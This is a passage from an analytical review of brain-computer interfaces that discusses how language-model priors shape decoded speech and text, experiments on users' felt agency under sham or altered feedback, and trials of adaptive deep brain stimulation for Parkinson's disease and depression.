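Other systems have retrained without asking the user to confirm the text. MDLinx's *Breakthrough tech translates thoughts to speech* mentions an implant for imagined handwriting that stayed above 93 per cent accuracy for more than 400 days by treating text from a language model as the right answer. This saves the user work and evidently works well on average. But whenever the language model replaces a rare word with a common one, the decoder trains on the replacement as if the user had intended it.

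### Measuring the brain's share

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a decoder's output comes from the brain and how much from the language model. They posted their preprint on medRxiv in August, and Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarises it. They used recordings from P300 spellers, which flash the rows and columns of a grid of letters in turn. When the letter the user is watching flashes, the brain produces a characteristic response, the P300, which scalp electrodes can detect.

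The researchers re-decoded 3,373 selections by 47 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, using 25 priors that ranged from simple counts of letter sequences to a language model with 46.7 billion parameters. They divided the shift in the system's probabilities between the brain signal and the prior. On average, the signal accounted for 0.914 of the shift (95 per cent confidence interval 0.896 to 0.934). In 4.4 per cent of selections, the combined system chose the right character where the signal alone would have missed it. The results hardly varied among the 21 priors that were neural language models.

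This is good evidence that the P300 spellers relied mostly on their users' brain signals. But an average share is a poor guide to any one letter. The prior's mean share was 8.6 per cent and its median only 2.9, so it must have counted for much more in some cases than in others. A prior that contributed 4 per cent in 95 selections out of 100 and 96 per cent in the other five would also have a mean share of 8.6 per cent, but it would have almost entirely determined those five letters.

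The 4.4 per cent includes only rescues. To judge whether a prior serves the user, we also need the number of overrides, where the prior replaced a letter that the signal alone had right. A prior that rescued 44 letters in a thousand and overrode 40 would hardly improve accuracy, and the overrides would probably fall on unusual words. If rescues were spread evenly, about a fifth of five-letter words would contain at least one. That wouldn't necessarily make those words less the user's own, since a rescued letter is by definition the one the user wanted.

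Researchers can count a rescue only when they know the right letter, and in free conversation they usually don't. People in conversation also use names, jokes and half-finished sentences, which may fit the prior less well. The analysis was also retrospective, so users did not see these language models' predictions as they spelled and could not change their plans in response, for instance by accepting an easier word. A share measured for single letters also doesn't apply to Harrell's implant, which ranks whole sentences.

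Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, suggest that the brain signal is now the main limit on P300 spellers and that better language models would improve them only slightly. In simulations with recordings from 78 healthy people, language models raised typing speed by up to about 45 per cent when the classifier was trained on the same person's data, and by up to about 75 per cent when it was trained on other people's. Several models came within about 5 per cent of a hypothetical model that always predicts the right word.

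Their speller also uses the prior before it has any signal. It flashes likely letters first and replaces some unlikely characters in the grid with up to six suggested words. This saves time on ordinary text, but someone who wants an unlikely letter has to wait longer for it and may find a suggested word in its place.

### When a language model rewrites the text

The prior can change the message much more if the language model receives only the decoded text. Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) describes a second preprint in which Gorenshtein's group tested this. The researchers added simulated typing errors to messages and had 20 openly available language models repair them, more than 4.2 million times in total. Among messages drawn from the vocabulary that people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis store for later use, the models changed the meaning of 2.2 per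 cent when the input had no errors and 60.3 per cent when 40 per cent of characters were wrong. Fluent mistakes outnumbered helpful repairs once 20 to 30 per cent of characters were wrong.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a system could report its confidence and ask for clarification when it is unsure. In this test, though, 28.4 per cent of the repairs that the models gave a confidence of 90 per cent or more did not preserve the message. Cautious editing and leaving doubtful messages alone both helped, but even the best policy changed the meaning of 18 messages in 100.

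The language model in Harrell's implant has less freedom because it only rescores 100 sentences that an earlier stage has already matched to his brain activity. His signals are far cleaner than the worst inputs in this test. The simulation also has no user, and a user who can see the rewritten message might reject many of the mistakes.

### A voice without a language model

Wairagkar and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, turned brain activity directly into sound without first decoding it into text. The delay is about 30 milliseconds, close to the natural delay between speaking and hearing oneself, according to ALS News Today's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*. The system also reproduces changes in intonation, so the user can ask a question, stress a word or sing.

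Without a language model, no separate bias toward common names can outweigh the evidence for "Maeve", although the network will have learned a much weaker bias toward sounds that are common in its training data. When the signal is poor, the listener should hear an unclear word and can ask for it again, whereas a text decoder would show a clear word that might be wrong. The voice also conveys intentions that text loses. "You're leaving" can be a statement, a question or a complaint, and Harrell's text decoder outputs the same two words for all three.

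In this design, the user can't check a sentence before others hear it. The words are still the user's own because, much as in ordinary speech, the user shapes them as they come out and can break off or rephrase. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues' concept of guidance control describes this well. Such control is possible only if the voice is clear enough for the user to steer by, and someone whose signal is too weak for that may be better served by a language model and a confirmation step.

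### Inner speech and a mental password

Harrell's decoder responds to attempted speech, and the attempt is a sign that he means to say something. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, instead decoded words that people only imagined saying. The New York Times (2025) reported that the computer often identified the words correctly. Doctrow, writing for the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, says that decoding imagined speech could make communication easier than it is with devices that require people to attempt speech.

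But people also talk silently to themselves when they count, rehearse a telephone number or think of a reply they would never give. Kunz's team therefore tested a mental password, a phrase the user thinks of to start decoding. The password has to be very reliable because inner speech is so frequent. If a user thought 5,000 other phrases a day and the software mistook one in a thousand for the password, it would start decoding by accident five times a day.

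Even a perfect password shows only that the user wants the device to listen, not that they mean to say any particular sentence. Someone might unlock the decoder to greet a visitor and then think that the visitor has put on weight. The words would come from the user's mind, and the decoder might reproduce them perfectly, but the user never meant to say them. Harrell uses a confirmation step to check whether the decoder got his words right, while this user would use one to decide whether to speak at all. It would help only if it came before the words appeared on a screen that others can see.

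### Choosing from suggested phrases

ChatBCI-Assist, from engineers at Rutgers University, relies on the language model for much more of the message. 张 (2026), in *无需逐字拼写*, describes it as a P300 speller that offers whole phrases based on the conversation and the user's earlier choices. If the user wants to say "I want water", the system might suggest "please pour me a glass of water". The user can accept a phrase or carry on spelling. In tests, users communicated nearly three times as fast as with a conventional dictionary-based speller when they could choose by meaning, and nearly twice as fast when they spelled letter by letter. They also found the system easier to use. The language model runs on a local computer, so private messages don't have to travel over the internet.

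Its predecessor, *ChatBCI* (2024), used a remote language model to suggest words. Seven people used it for two tasks. In one, they made up a sentence before spelling it, so the researchers could compare the result with the planned sentence. In the other, they improvised a sentence from the suggestions. An improvised sentence may begin as one of Maslen and Rainey's hazy intentions, with no earlier version to compare it with. The researchers could measure how quickly people produced such sentences, but not whether they would have written something else without the suggestions.

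Łysoń (2026) explains in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* that the Rutgers team set out to reduce the number of decisions a message requires, rather than to read the brain more precisely. The team adapted the language model to messages about the needs of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. That is a sensible prior for someone who wants water or a pillow, but it may be a poor one for someone like Harrell, who uses his implant to run meetings and make jokes.

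Users can make a phrase their own by choosing it, as people do when they sign a letter someone else drafted. A short response can also be as sincere as a long one. A choice among six phrases carries at most 2.6 bits of information, but that may be all the user needs to express. It matters more whether the options include what the user wants to say and how hard it is to reject them all.

Spelling out a sentence can take much longer than accepting a suggested one. In the spellers that Parthasarathy and colleagues simulated, the rows and columns take 1.5 seconds to flash once each, so a selection that needs five rounds takes 7.5 seconds. "Please pour me a glass of water" has 31 characters, including spaces, so spelling it would take almost four minutes, while accepting it as a suggestion would take 7.5 seconds. A user who would have put it more bluntly, or who wanted to add a joke, will often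 decide that the suggestion is close enough. They endorse the sentence, but partly because spelling their own would be so slow. This will count as a success on any measure of speed that requires only the right meaning, even though the tone has changed.

The designers could make it easier for patients to disagree by offering more varied suggestions. If a nurse asks whether the patient would like a visitor and every phrase on the screen is a polite yes, the patient has to spell out a refusal letter by letter. A list with one yes, one no and one "not today" would take just as long to read, and the nurse would learn something from the patient's choice that the language model couldn't have predicted.

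## Laboratory tests of whether decoded actions feel like one's own

Someone who watches a cursor reach its target may feel that they steered it there. Psychologists have used neural interfaces to test how far this feeling depends on actual control. The feeling and the control are hard to separate with an ordinary hand, because the hand nearly always does what its owner intends. An interface puts a computer between the intention and the movement, and researchers can make the computer delay, reverse or ignore the command it decodes.

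### How the feeling arises and how to measure it

On the predictive account, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict what the movement will look and feel like, and a match between prediction and feedback produces the sense of agency. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026) start from this account in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* and reason that people who have lost sensation in a limb may feel less agency. On the rival account, the feeling is an inference after the event. If what happened matches what people intended, they conclude that they did it. On cue-integration theories, which combine the two accounts, the brain uses both kinds of evidence and weights them by context.

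Researchers usually ask people directly whether an action felt like their own, and people answer yes or no or on a scale. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) also describes an indirect measure. People press a key, hear a tone a moment later and judge the delay. They typically judge it shorter when they chose to press the key than when a machine pushed their finger down, an effect psychologists call intentional binding. People don't have to think about who caused what, but a short estimate means little without an involuntary movement to compare it with.

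### Delayed, reversed and random cursors

Evans and colleagues ran two experiments, with eight and seven healthy people. An arrow cued participants to imagine clasping the left or right hand, and a decoder used their EEG to move a cursor left or right. The researchers dismissed anyone who could not learn to control the cursor in training. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

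When the cursor followed the decoded signal without delay, people said yes on 84 per cent of trials. A delay of 3.75 seconds cut this to 58 per cent. When the software reversed the decoded direction, they said yes on only 20 to 34 per cent of trials, and the delay made no significant difference. In the second experiment, delays of less than a second had no effect, although delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can weaken the sense of agency over ordinary movements. People may tolerate more delay from an interface because it is already sluggish.

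The decoder's accuracy was about the same in all conditions, at around 77 per cent in the first experiment, so the drop in felt control did not come from worse brain signals. Felt control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the instructed direction. People reported control half the time when this share was about 62 per cent with a faithful cursor and about 68 per cent with a reversed one, which was not a significant difference.

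This explains why departing from the decoded signal could sometimes strengthen the feeling of control. Suppose the arrow points left, but the decoder wrongly reads "right" for three quarters of the trial. A cursor that followed the decoder would go the wrong way for most of the trial. A reversed cursor would go left for three quarters of the trial, and the participant would probably report being in control of it. After the researchers accounted for the cursor's direction, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07 per cent of the remaining variation in participants' answers.

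On some trials the cursor moved at random, regardless of brain activity. On average, people still reported control on 39 per cent of these trials, with very large differences between individuals.

Evans and colleagues conclude that inference after the event explains their results better than prediction does, but the experiment does not clearly separate the two, because participants could observe the decoder's output only through the cursor. They would give the same answers whether their brains predicted that imagining the left hand would move the cursor left or compared the cursor with the arrow afterwards. The experiment is better evidence that the feeling tracks the match between aim and outcome than it is about how the brain produces the feeling. The screening also removed people with poor control, which reduced the variation in accuracy that could have affected the answers.

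### A robotic hand without sensation

Caspar's team tested whether the sense of agency weakens when people don't feel their body move. In their first study, 27 people pressed a key with their own finger and estimated the delay before a tone. They then did the same with a robotic hand, which pressed the key when an EEG decoder detected that they were imagining a hand movement. If bodily sensation were essential to the sense of agency, their estimates should have been longer with the robotic hand. The average estimates did not differ, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference by about five to one.

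Caspar and colleagues take this as evidence that people can feel agency without bodily sensation, but they acknowledge that the lack of an involuntary condition limits what they can conclude. The two hands also differed in a way the averages don't show. After the shortest delay, of 100 milliseconds, people estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. After the longest, they estimated 624 with their own hand and 541 with the robotic one. The researchers suggest that different mechanisms may be at work. A more mundane possibility is that people judged time less precisely with the robotic hand and their estimates drifted towards the middle of the range, which would lengthen the short estimates, shorten the long ones and leave the average unchanged.

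Tiredness could have caused this effect. Participants rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10 after using the robotic hand and 3.1 after using their own, but they always used the robotic hand second. In the second study, 30 new people trained over two days. On the second day, the task tired them less and the decoder's accuracy rose from 59.5 to 61.7 per cent, but they did not feel significantly more in control. Neither study isolated fatigue, so its effect on the sense of agency remains uncertain.

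Poor controllability had a clearer effect. In both studies, people with a more accurate decoder felt more in control, although nobody had told them their scores. Caspar and colleagues argue from this that agency over an interface need not be an illusion. This is fair, but a more accurate decoder also moves the hand at the right moment more often, so people would feel more in control just by comparing what they intended with what the hand did.

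The two measures of agency were only weakly correlated. In the second study, people tended to give shorter estimates on trials where they felt more in control, but the rank correlation was only −0.11, or about 1 per cent of the variation. The estimates were even more weakly correlated, at 0.06, with how hard people had found it to move the hand. With more than 3,000 trials, even correlations this small are statistically significant.

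### Moving a paralysed man's own hand

A virtual or robotic hand gives its user visual feedback but little sensation. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, worked with a man who could receive both. A spinal cord injury had paralysed his hands, and for two years he had used a 96-electrode implant in his motor cortex. When he attempted one of four hand movements, the decoder identified it and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles that perform it. A screen hid his real hand and showed a virtual one in its place.

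The researchers sometimes made the participant's hand, the virtual hand or both do the opposite of what the decoder had identified, for example opening instead of closing. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement.

| What he saw and felt | Trials on which he reported agency |
|---|---|
| Informative vision only: decoded movement | 94% |
| Informative vision only: opposite movement | 5% |
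| Informative sensation only: decoded movement | 98% |
| Informative sensation only: opposite movement | 9% |
| Saw and felt the decoded movement | 100% |
| Felt the decoded movement, saw the opposite | 69% |
| Saw the decoded movement, felt the opposite | 52% |
| Saw and felt the opposite movement | 8% |

When vision and sensation conflicted, sensation counted for somewhat more. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, no sensation conflicted with vision. The two results are compatible if people use whatever evidence they have, as cue-integration theories hold.

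The man's brain activity triggered the opposite movements, since the sleeve acted only when the decoder had recognised an attempt, but he disowned more than nine in ten of them. He seems to have judged whether he had meant to make each movement rather than whether he had set it off.

The feedback also changed the signal the decoder was reading. Once the sleeve had moved his hand, activity in his motor cortex resembled the actual movement more than the one he had attempted. The decoder identified his attempt more accurately when the two matched, but its evidence for the opposite movement grew when they conflicted. Serino and colleagues rightly see the first effect as a benefit, because a correct movement helps to sustain itself. The second effect is a problem for any system that keeps learning from activity recorded after the device has acted. If the device makes the wrong movement, the brain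 signal will partly reflect that movement, and the software could treat its own error as the user's intention.

Activity in the motor cortex also differed between trials on which he did and did not report agency, but most of this difference came from the feedback itself. After the researchers removed the effects of feedback and type of movement, the slower field potentials explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in a score that combined his answers with his confidence in them. With one kind of conflicting feedback, the decoder was more accurate on trials where he reported agency. The researchers suggest that the feeling itself affects performance, but a clearer attempt at the movement could equally have produced both the feeling and the accuracy. EPFL's *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022), an announcement from the Swiss institute where some of the team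 work, goes further, saying the team used the neural signals of agency to improve control, although the experiment manipulated the feedback, not those signals.

In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trials on which vision and sensation had conflicted, looking at brain activity before the hand moved. The participant's reported sense of agency depended partly on whether a rhythm of about eight cycles a second was near a peak or a trough a quarter of a second before the movement. He had no feedback at that point, so inference after the event can't fully explain his reports.

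Bertoni and colleagues found the same pattern with a measure based on time. The man watched a rotating clock and reported where its hand had stood when his own hand moved. He placed the movement about 498 milliseconds too early when his own command had triggered it and 384 milliseconds too early when the sleeve had moved his hand at random. This experiment included a comparison with involuntary movement, which the robotic-hand study lacked, but it tested only one person, and the researchers say the measure needs further validation.

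### Agency without control

Bertoni's team then trained 30 healthy people to use an EEG interface that closed a virtual hand when they imagined the movement. In the main experiment, the interface controlled the hand on a third of the trials. The rest were sham trials, in which the hand closed 3 to 5.5 seconds after a start signal, regardless of the person's brain activity. The researchers had tuned the real interface to take about 3 to 6 seconds, so the delay didn't reveal which trials were shams.

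On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated their agency at 5.57 on average with real control and 5.75 with the sham. The standard error of the difference was about 0.18, so real control may have felt slightly better, but probably not by more than 0.2 points. The averages themselves mean little, because participants had been told to use the whole scale and treat 5 as the midpoint. When the researchers revealed the sham at the end, every participant said they had been unaware of it. For 17 of the 30 participants, ratings fell significantly as the wait grew longer, so people were judging how responsive the hand was even when they were not controlling it.

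A brain signal can mislead an auditor in the same way as the rating. In this experiment, the phase of a similar rhythm before the movement again predicted how much agency people felt, both in the motor cortex and in a neighbouring area that helps to prepare movements. But the researchers analysed only the sham trials, so the signal predicted how much control people felt over movements they had not caused. *Neural substrates of cognitive control under the belief of getting neurofeedback training* likewise reports that a wide network of brain areas was more active when people tried to control a moving bar than when they merely watched it, although the feedback was a sham.

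Other laboratories have produced the same illusion. Van Acken (2012), in *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, led people to believe they controlled a virtual hand whose gestures were preprogrammed. Vlek, van Acken and colleagues, in *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency*, discuss the legal and ethical implications of such mistaken judgments.

Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, told 36 people that they could close a virtual third hand by imagining it closing. The EEG cap was not connected, and the hand closed at random on 80 per cent of the trials. Asked whether they had controlled the hand, participants gave a median answer one step below strong agreement on a seven-step scale. Seven people gave neutral or negative answers, and Bashford and Mehring suspect that some of them had realised the hand was not responding to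 them. Eight participants later repeated the imagery after being told that they had no control, and none of them felt any, which suggests that the feeling of control depended heavily on what they believed about the machine.

Adding sham responses to a working interface can also increase people's sense of agency. *Mine Works Better* cites a study by Alimardani and colleagues in which the real interface responded to 80 per cent of attempts. When sham responses raised this to 90 per cent, the average agency rating rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In another study it cites, by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup, flattering feedback improved the actual performance of people who had been doing badly but worsened that of people who had been doing well. The paper's own experiment, with 22 healthy people, compared a lifelike virtual hand with a pair of blocks that closed in the same way. Participants controlled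 both about equally well, but the hand felt more like part of their body, and this raised their sense of agency after adjusting for performance. A designer could therefore raise agency ratings by making the virtual hand more lifelike, without changing the decoder.

People do not always credit themselves with decoded actions. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of a consumer EEG headset reported only partial or low control, and some attributed part of what happened to the computer or an algorithm.

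### Agency ratings as an audit tool

An auditor cannot tell from agency ratings whether a device followed the user's intention or substituted its own. Ratings may stay high when software corrects or replaces the user's command, as long as the result matches the user's aim. They may also fall when a decoder follows the signal faithfully but slowly. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, the faithful cursor received almost a third fewer "yes" answers when it ran 3.75 seconds late.

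Ratings are still worth collecting because people may reasonably care about feeling in control for its own sake, and designers can try to preserve that feeling while giving more help. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, mention earlier studies in which well-timed stimulation made people push a button faster without reducing their sense of agency. Ratings also reveal obvious errors, as the paralysed man's answers show.

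The usefulness of control ratings depends on how the auditor sorts them. Suppose people report control whenever the outcome matches their aim. If a user usually wants A and only sometimes B, average ratings could favour the predicting system from the earlier example, which always chose A, over a decoder that followed the signal. Sorting the ratings by what the user wanted would reveal the problem, because the user would report no control every time they wanted B.

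A few clear cases are enough to show that felt control can differ from actual control, and several groups have found such cases in dozens of people. The samples are too small, however, to show how often this happens in daily use. Nearly all the participants were also healthy beginners using slow EEG interfaces, and an experienced implant user may be harder to mislead. Serino's team tested whether such a user would notice a wrong movement, but not whether he would notice that software had supplied the right one after the decoder had failed.

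A more serious limitation is that the researchers assigned the aims. Participants could usually choose at most when to act. The researchers always knew the intended aim, as they did in UCLA's copilot experiments, so they could easily build a convincing sham. Software in someone's home has to guess what the user wants, and the user will notice many of its wrong guesses. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how easily people mistake the software's choices for their own.

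The bias could reverse when people's aims are less definite. Someone told to imagine clasping the left hand knows exactly what should happen and can check the result against it, but a speaker with only a hazy intention can't, and so may overestimate their control. None of these experiments tested people whose aims were still forming when the output arrived.

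## Deep brain stimulation steered by brain signals

In those experiments, people were at least trying to close a hand or move a cursor. An adaptive deep brain stimulator decodes a patient's state from a biomarker such as beta power, without any command from the patient. Its objective is to bring that biomarker to a target, and people other than the patient usually choose both the biomarker and the target.

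### From a constant dose to a changing one

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them under the skin to a stimulator, generally in the chest. In Parkinson's disease the usual sites are the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus internus, two small structures that help control movement. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current day and night. Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, explain that clinicians find the level by trial and error and must allow for the patient's worst symptoms. The current can also slur speech or cause tingling, so a patient may have side effects all day even if the symptoms are bad for only a few hours.

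Most patients with stimulators still take levodopa, a drug whose effect rises and falls with each dose. They become slow and stiff as the drug wears off, and when its effect peaks they may have dyskinesia, involuntary movements that stimulation can make worse. An adaptive stimulator should give more current when the drug wears off and less when its effect peaks.

*Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* describes an early test with eight patients, in which beta power switched the current on and off. The device stimulated less than half the time. Motor scores still improved by 66 per cent when the assessors knew which treatment was running, and by 50 per cent when independent experts scored videos without knowing. Expectation may not explain the whole difference, because the experts could not judge rigidity from a video, but the gap is a reason for caution about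 unblinded trials.

### Setting the thresholds

ADAPT-PD, the main trial of adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease, used Medtronic's Percept stimulator. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians set it up. For dual threshold, the slower of the stimulator's two modes, clinicians followed these steps:

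1. The clinician looks for a peak in the patient's brain activity between 8 and 30 cycles a second, a range that covers beta rhythms and the slower alpha rhythms. The device will track the power in a band 5 cycles wide around the peak.
2. With the patient off medication, the clinician finds the highest safe current that controls the symptoms with as few side effects as possible. This is the upper limit. With the patient on medication, the lowest current that still controls the symptoms becomes the lower limit.
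3. Off medication again, the clinician sets the current to its lower limit and records the average power for 30 seconds. That reading becomes the upper threshold. The average power at the upper limit becomes the lower threshold.
4. The device now raises the current when the power is above the upper threshold, reduces it when the power is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it alone. By default it ramps up over 2.5 minutes and down over five.
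5. The clinician checks the result once medication has taken effect, and adjusts the settings during up to two months of use in the clinic and at home.

Suppose the current can range from 2 to 3 milliamps, and the patient's signal when off medication averages 10 units at the lower current and 6 at the higher. Before the morning tablet the signal is at 12, so the current climbs to 3. The tablet brings the signal down to 5, and the current falls to 2. If the signal then rises to 8 and settles there, the current stays at 2. Had the signal dropped from 12 to 8 and gone no lower, the current would have stayed at 3, so the same reading can go with either current depending on what came before.

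These thresholds are the beta power readings from one patient's brain at two currents a clinician had judged acceptable. They aren't based on any measurement of how much beta power is healthy. The clinician presumably listened to the patient when choosing those currents, but afterwards the patient's opinion can change them only at the next adjustment.

The faster mode has a single threshold and moves the current between its limits in 250 milliseconds. Its designers wanted to shorten bursts of beta activity that last more than half a second, which researchers have linked to worse symptoms. If the signal on one side of the brain crosses the threshold, the current changes on both sides.

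Beta power is a useful but rough biomarker. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, report that differences in beta activity explain about 17 to 20 per cent of the variation in motor symptoms between patients, and that beta activity does not track tremor. They add that this figure doesn't directly describe the moment-to-moment changes within one patient that the device responds to. Heartbeats and movements can also contaminate the recording and change the dose of stimulation for no medical reason.

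### The ADAPT-PD trial

The trial enrolled 68 people already stable on constant stimulation. According to its main report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), those who tolerated both adaptive modes used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. The researchers evaluated 40 people in the dual-threshold mode and 35 in the single-threshold mode. Participants kept diaries of good time, the hours with symptoms under control and no troublesome dyskinesia.

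A mode succeeded if at least half of its users avoided a large loss of good time compared with constant stimulation. The researchers set the limit afterwards, at two hours a day. With dual threshold, 91 per cent of users stayed within the limit, and with single threshold, 79 per cent did. This test is lenient, because a device that reduced every participant's good time by an hour and 50 minutes a day would have scored 100 per cent.

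The average changes are more informative. In a conference abstract, Bronte-Stewart reports that patients gained an average of 1.4 hours of good time a day with dual threshold (standard deviation 3.0) and 0.6 hours with single threshold (standard deviation 3.6). Koeglsperger and colleagues add that 22 people gained good time and 13 lost it with dual threshold. With single threshold, 13 gained and 16 lost good time, even though the average rose. For comparison, patients who start deep brain stimulation or a similar treatment often gain three to five hours a day.

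Participants knew when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation, which could have influenced their diaries. The analysis also left out about a third of those enrolled, who had no usable signal or could not tolerate the adaptive modes. Parkinson's News Today's *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology* reports that patients preferred the new system. Of the 45 who reached the long-term phase, 44 continued with it, which is 65 per cent of everyone who enrolled.

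Koeglsperger and colleagues report that around 45 per cent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good time with it. They suggest these patients may have valued steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at particular times of day. Expectation could also have influenced the preferences. If the preferences were sound, even a stimulator that maximised good time directly, without using a biomarker, would have given these patients a treatment they liked less.

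The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in 2025. Later results are encouraging but come from few people. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports on eight patients using the commercial system. Their well-being improved on average (p = 0.007), though only three improved significantly as individuals. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but none of the patients was blinded. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes another algorithm, which responds to the length of beta bursts and was designed for people whose feet suddenly freeze as they walk. It helped them about as much as constant stimulation did.

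### Starting from the patient's complaint

In *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2023) gave patients a say in the algorithm's objective. A specialist first optimised each patient's constant stimulation over 11 to 31 months, and the patients also adjusted it themselves at home. Each patient then named the motor symptom that still bothered them most. The researchers also tracked a symptom of the opposite kind, for example dyskinesia if the complaint was slowness, so they would notice if the algorithm relieved one symptom by worsening the other.

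The team searched a wide range of frequencies in the subthalamic nucleus and the sensorimotor cortex while the stimulator was running, rather than assuming that beta power was the right signal. Beta power tracked symptoms at home in only one of the five hemispheres studied. The best predictor was a narrow gamma rhythm at half the stimulation frequency, about 65 cycles a second. This rhythm is strong when medication is working and weak when it has worn off. The algorithm therefore reduces the current when gamma power is high, the reverse of the rule for beta.

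The patients spent about a month on each kind of stimulation at home, in randomly ordered blocks of several days, without knowing which was running. All three in this first report spent less time with their most bothersome symptom when stimulation was adaptive (p < 0.001 for each), and the opposite symptom did not get worse. Two also reported a better quality of life. The final version, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), covers four men and confirms the benefit. In *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the team reported that adaptive stimulation cut time with the most bothersome symptom by about 50 per cent.

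Because this study was blinded, it is better evidence than ADAPT-PD that adaptive stimulation can help a particular person, although four people are too few to show how often it would. In the first report, adaptive stimulation delivered about 15 per cent more electrical energy than constant stimulation while patients were awake. The larger dose could explain part of the benefit, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the specialist had spent months looking for the best constant dose.

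### One sleeping patient, two opposite doses

The gamma rhythm also fades during sleep. So does beta power, and the table shows what each device would do as a result.

| Patient's state | Beta power | Current from a beta-based device | Gamma power | Current from a gamma-based device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, medication worn off | High | Rises | Low | Rises |
| Awake, medication working | Low | Falls | High | Falls |
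| Asleep | Low | Falls | Low | Rises |

The devices adjust stimulation in the same way during the day, but at night one raises the current and the other lowers it for the same sleeping patient. Both responses have been reported in patients. The three patients in Oehrn and colleagues' first report spent 96 per cent of the night at the higher current and received about 35 per cent more energy overnight than with constant stimulation. In the ADAPT-PD participant whose recordings Stanslaski and colleagues present, beta power and current both fell at night.

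Neither response is based on what the patient wants. The researchers chose gamma because it predicted the symptoms that patients reported, and a sleeping patient reports none. Someone who wakes too stiff to turn over might want the higher current, while someone whose side effects disturb their sleep might want the lower one. A clinician could use a timer to set the current at night, but would have to ask the patient which level to choose.

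Movement can cause a similar problem. *Cortico-basal oscillations index naturalistic movements during deep brain stimulation* found that this gamma rhythm also rises during ordinary movement. A patient who gets up to cook might therefore trigger a cut in the current just when they need to move well. The algorithm Oehrn's team used works over minutes to hours, which should protect against brief movements but not long periods of activity.

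### A biomarker for one woman's depression

Researchers studying depression depend on what patients say about their mood, because the illness has no tremor or stiffness for a clinician to observe. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) treated a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had begun in childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had failed.

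Surgeons first inserted ten electrodes for ten days. The woman repeatedly rated her depression and anxiety, and the researchers sorted the ratings into states of high and low severity. They then used software to search for brain activity that distinguished the two. Gamma power in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, did so with 77 per cent accuracy. The team also stimulated different parts of the brain. Current in the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, part of the reward pathway, improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.

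She then received a permanent implant, a NeuroPace device already used for epilepsy, with one lead in each of these two regions. For about two and a half months, it only recorded while the researchers tuned the detector. After that, the device delivered six seconds of current, too weak for her to feel, whenever gamma power crossed a threshold. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 within 12 days, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission.

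Evening stimulation disturbed her sleep, so the researchers capped the treatment at 300 bursts a day, or half an hour in total, with the count restarting at 07:00. The biomarker crossed its threshold about 468 times a day on average, and the device reached the cap on 81 per cent of days, typically at about 19:40. She therefore received the same dose on most days. A timer that gave one burst every two and a half minutes from 07:00 would have delivered 300 bursts by the same time.

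The number of detections rose and fell with her daily ratings, so the signal carried information about her mood. But the study can't show that she needed a device that responded to that signal. Scangos and colleagues say they did not set out to test efficacy, and that the clinicians sometimes knew which stimulation she was receiving.

Her own ratings trained the detector, which gave her more influence over the biomarker than a patient with a beta-based stimulator has. But they recorded how bad she felt, not whether she wanted treatment at that moment. If someone with such a device lost a parent, they might report the same sadness, guilt and fatigue as in a depressive episode. The better the biomarker tracked those feelings, the more reliably grief would trigger stimulation. The signal could be identical whether the patient wanted relief or wanted to get through the funeral without stimulation.

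Researchers worry about the opposite mistake too. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive stimulation. One imagined a patient who has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The device mistakes the patient's happiness for hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, and reduces the stimulation. The patient then becomes depressed again.

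### Depression trials before and since

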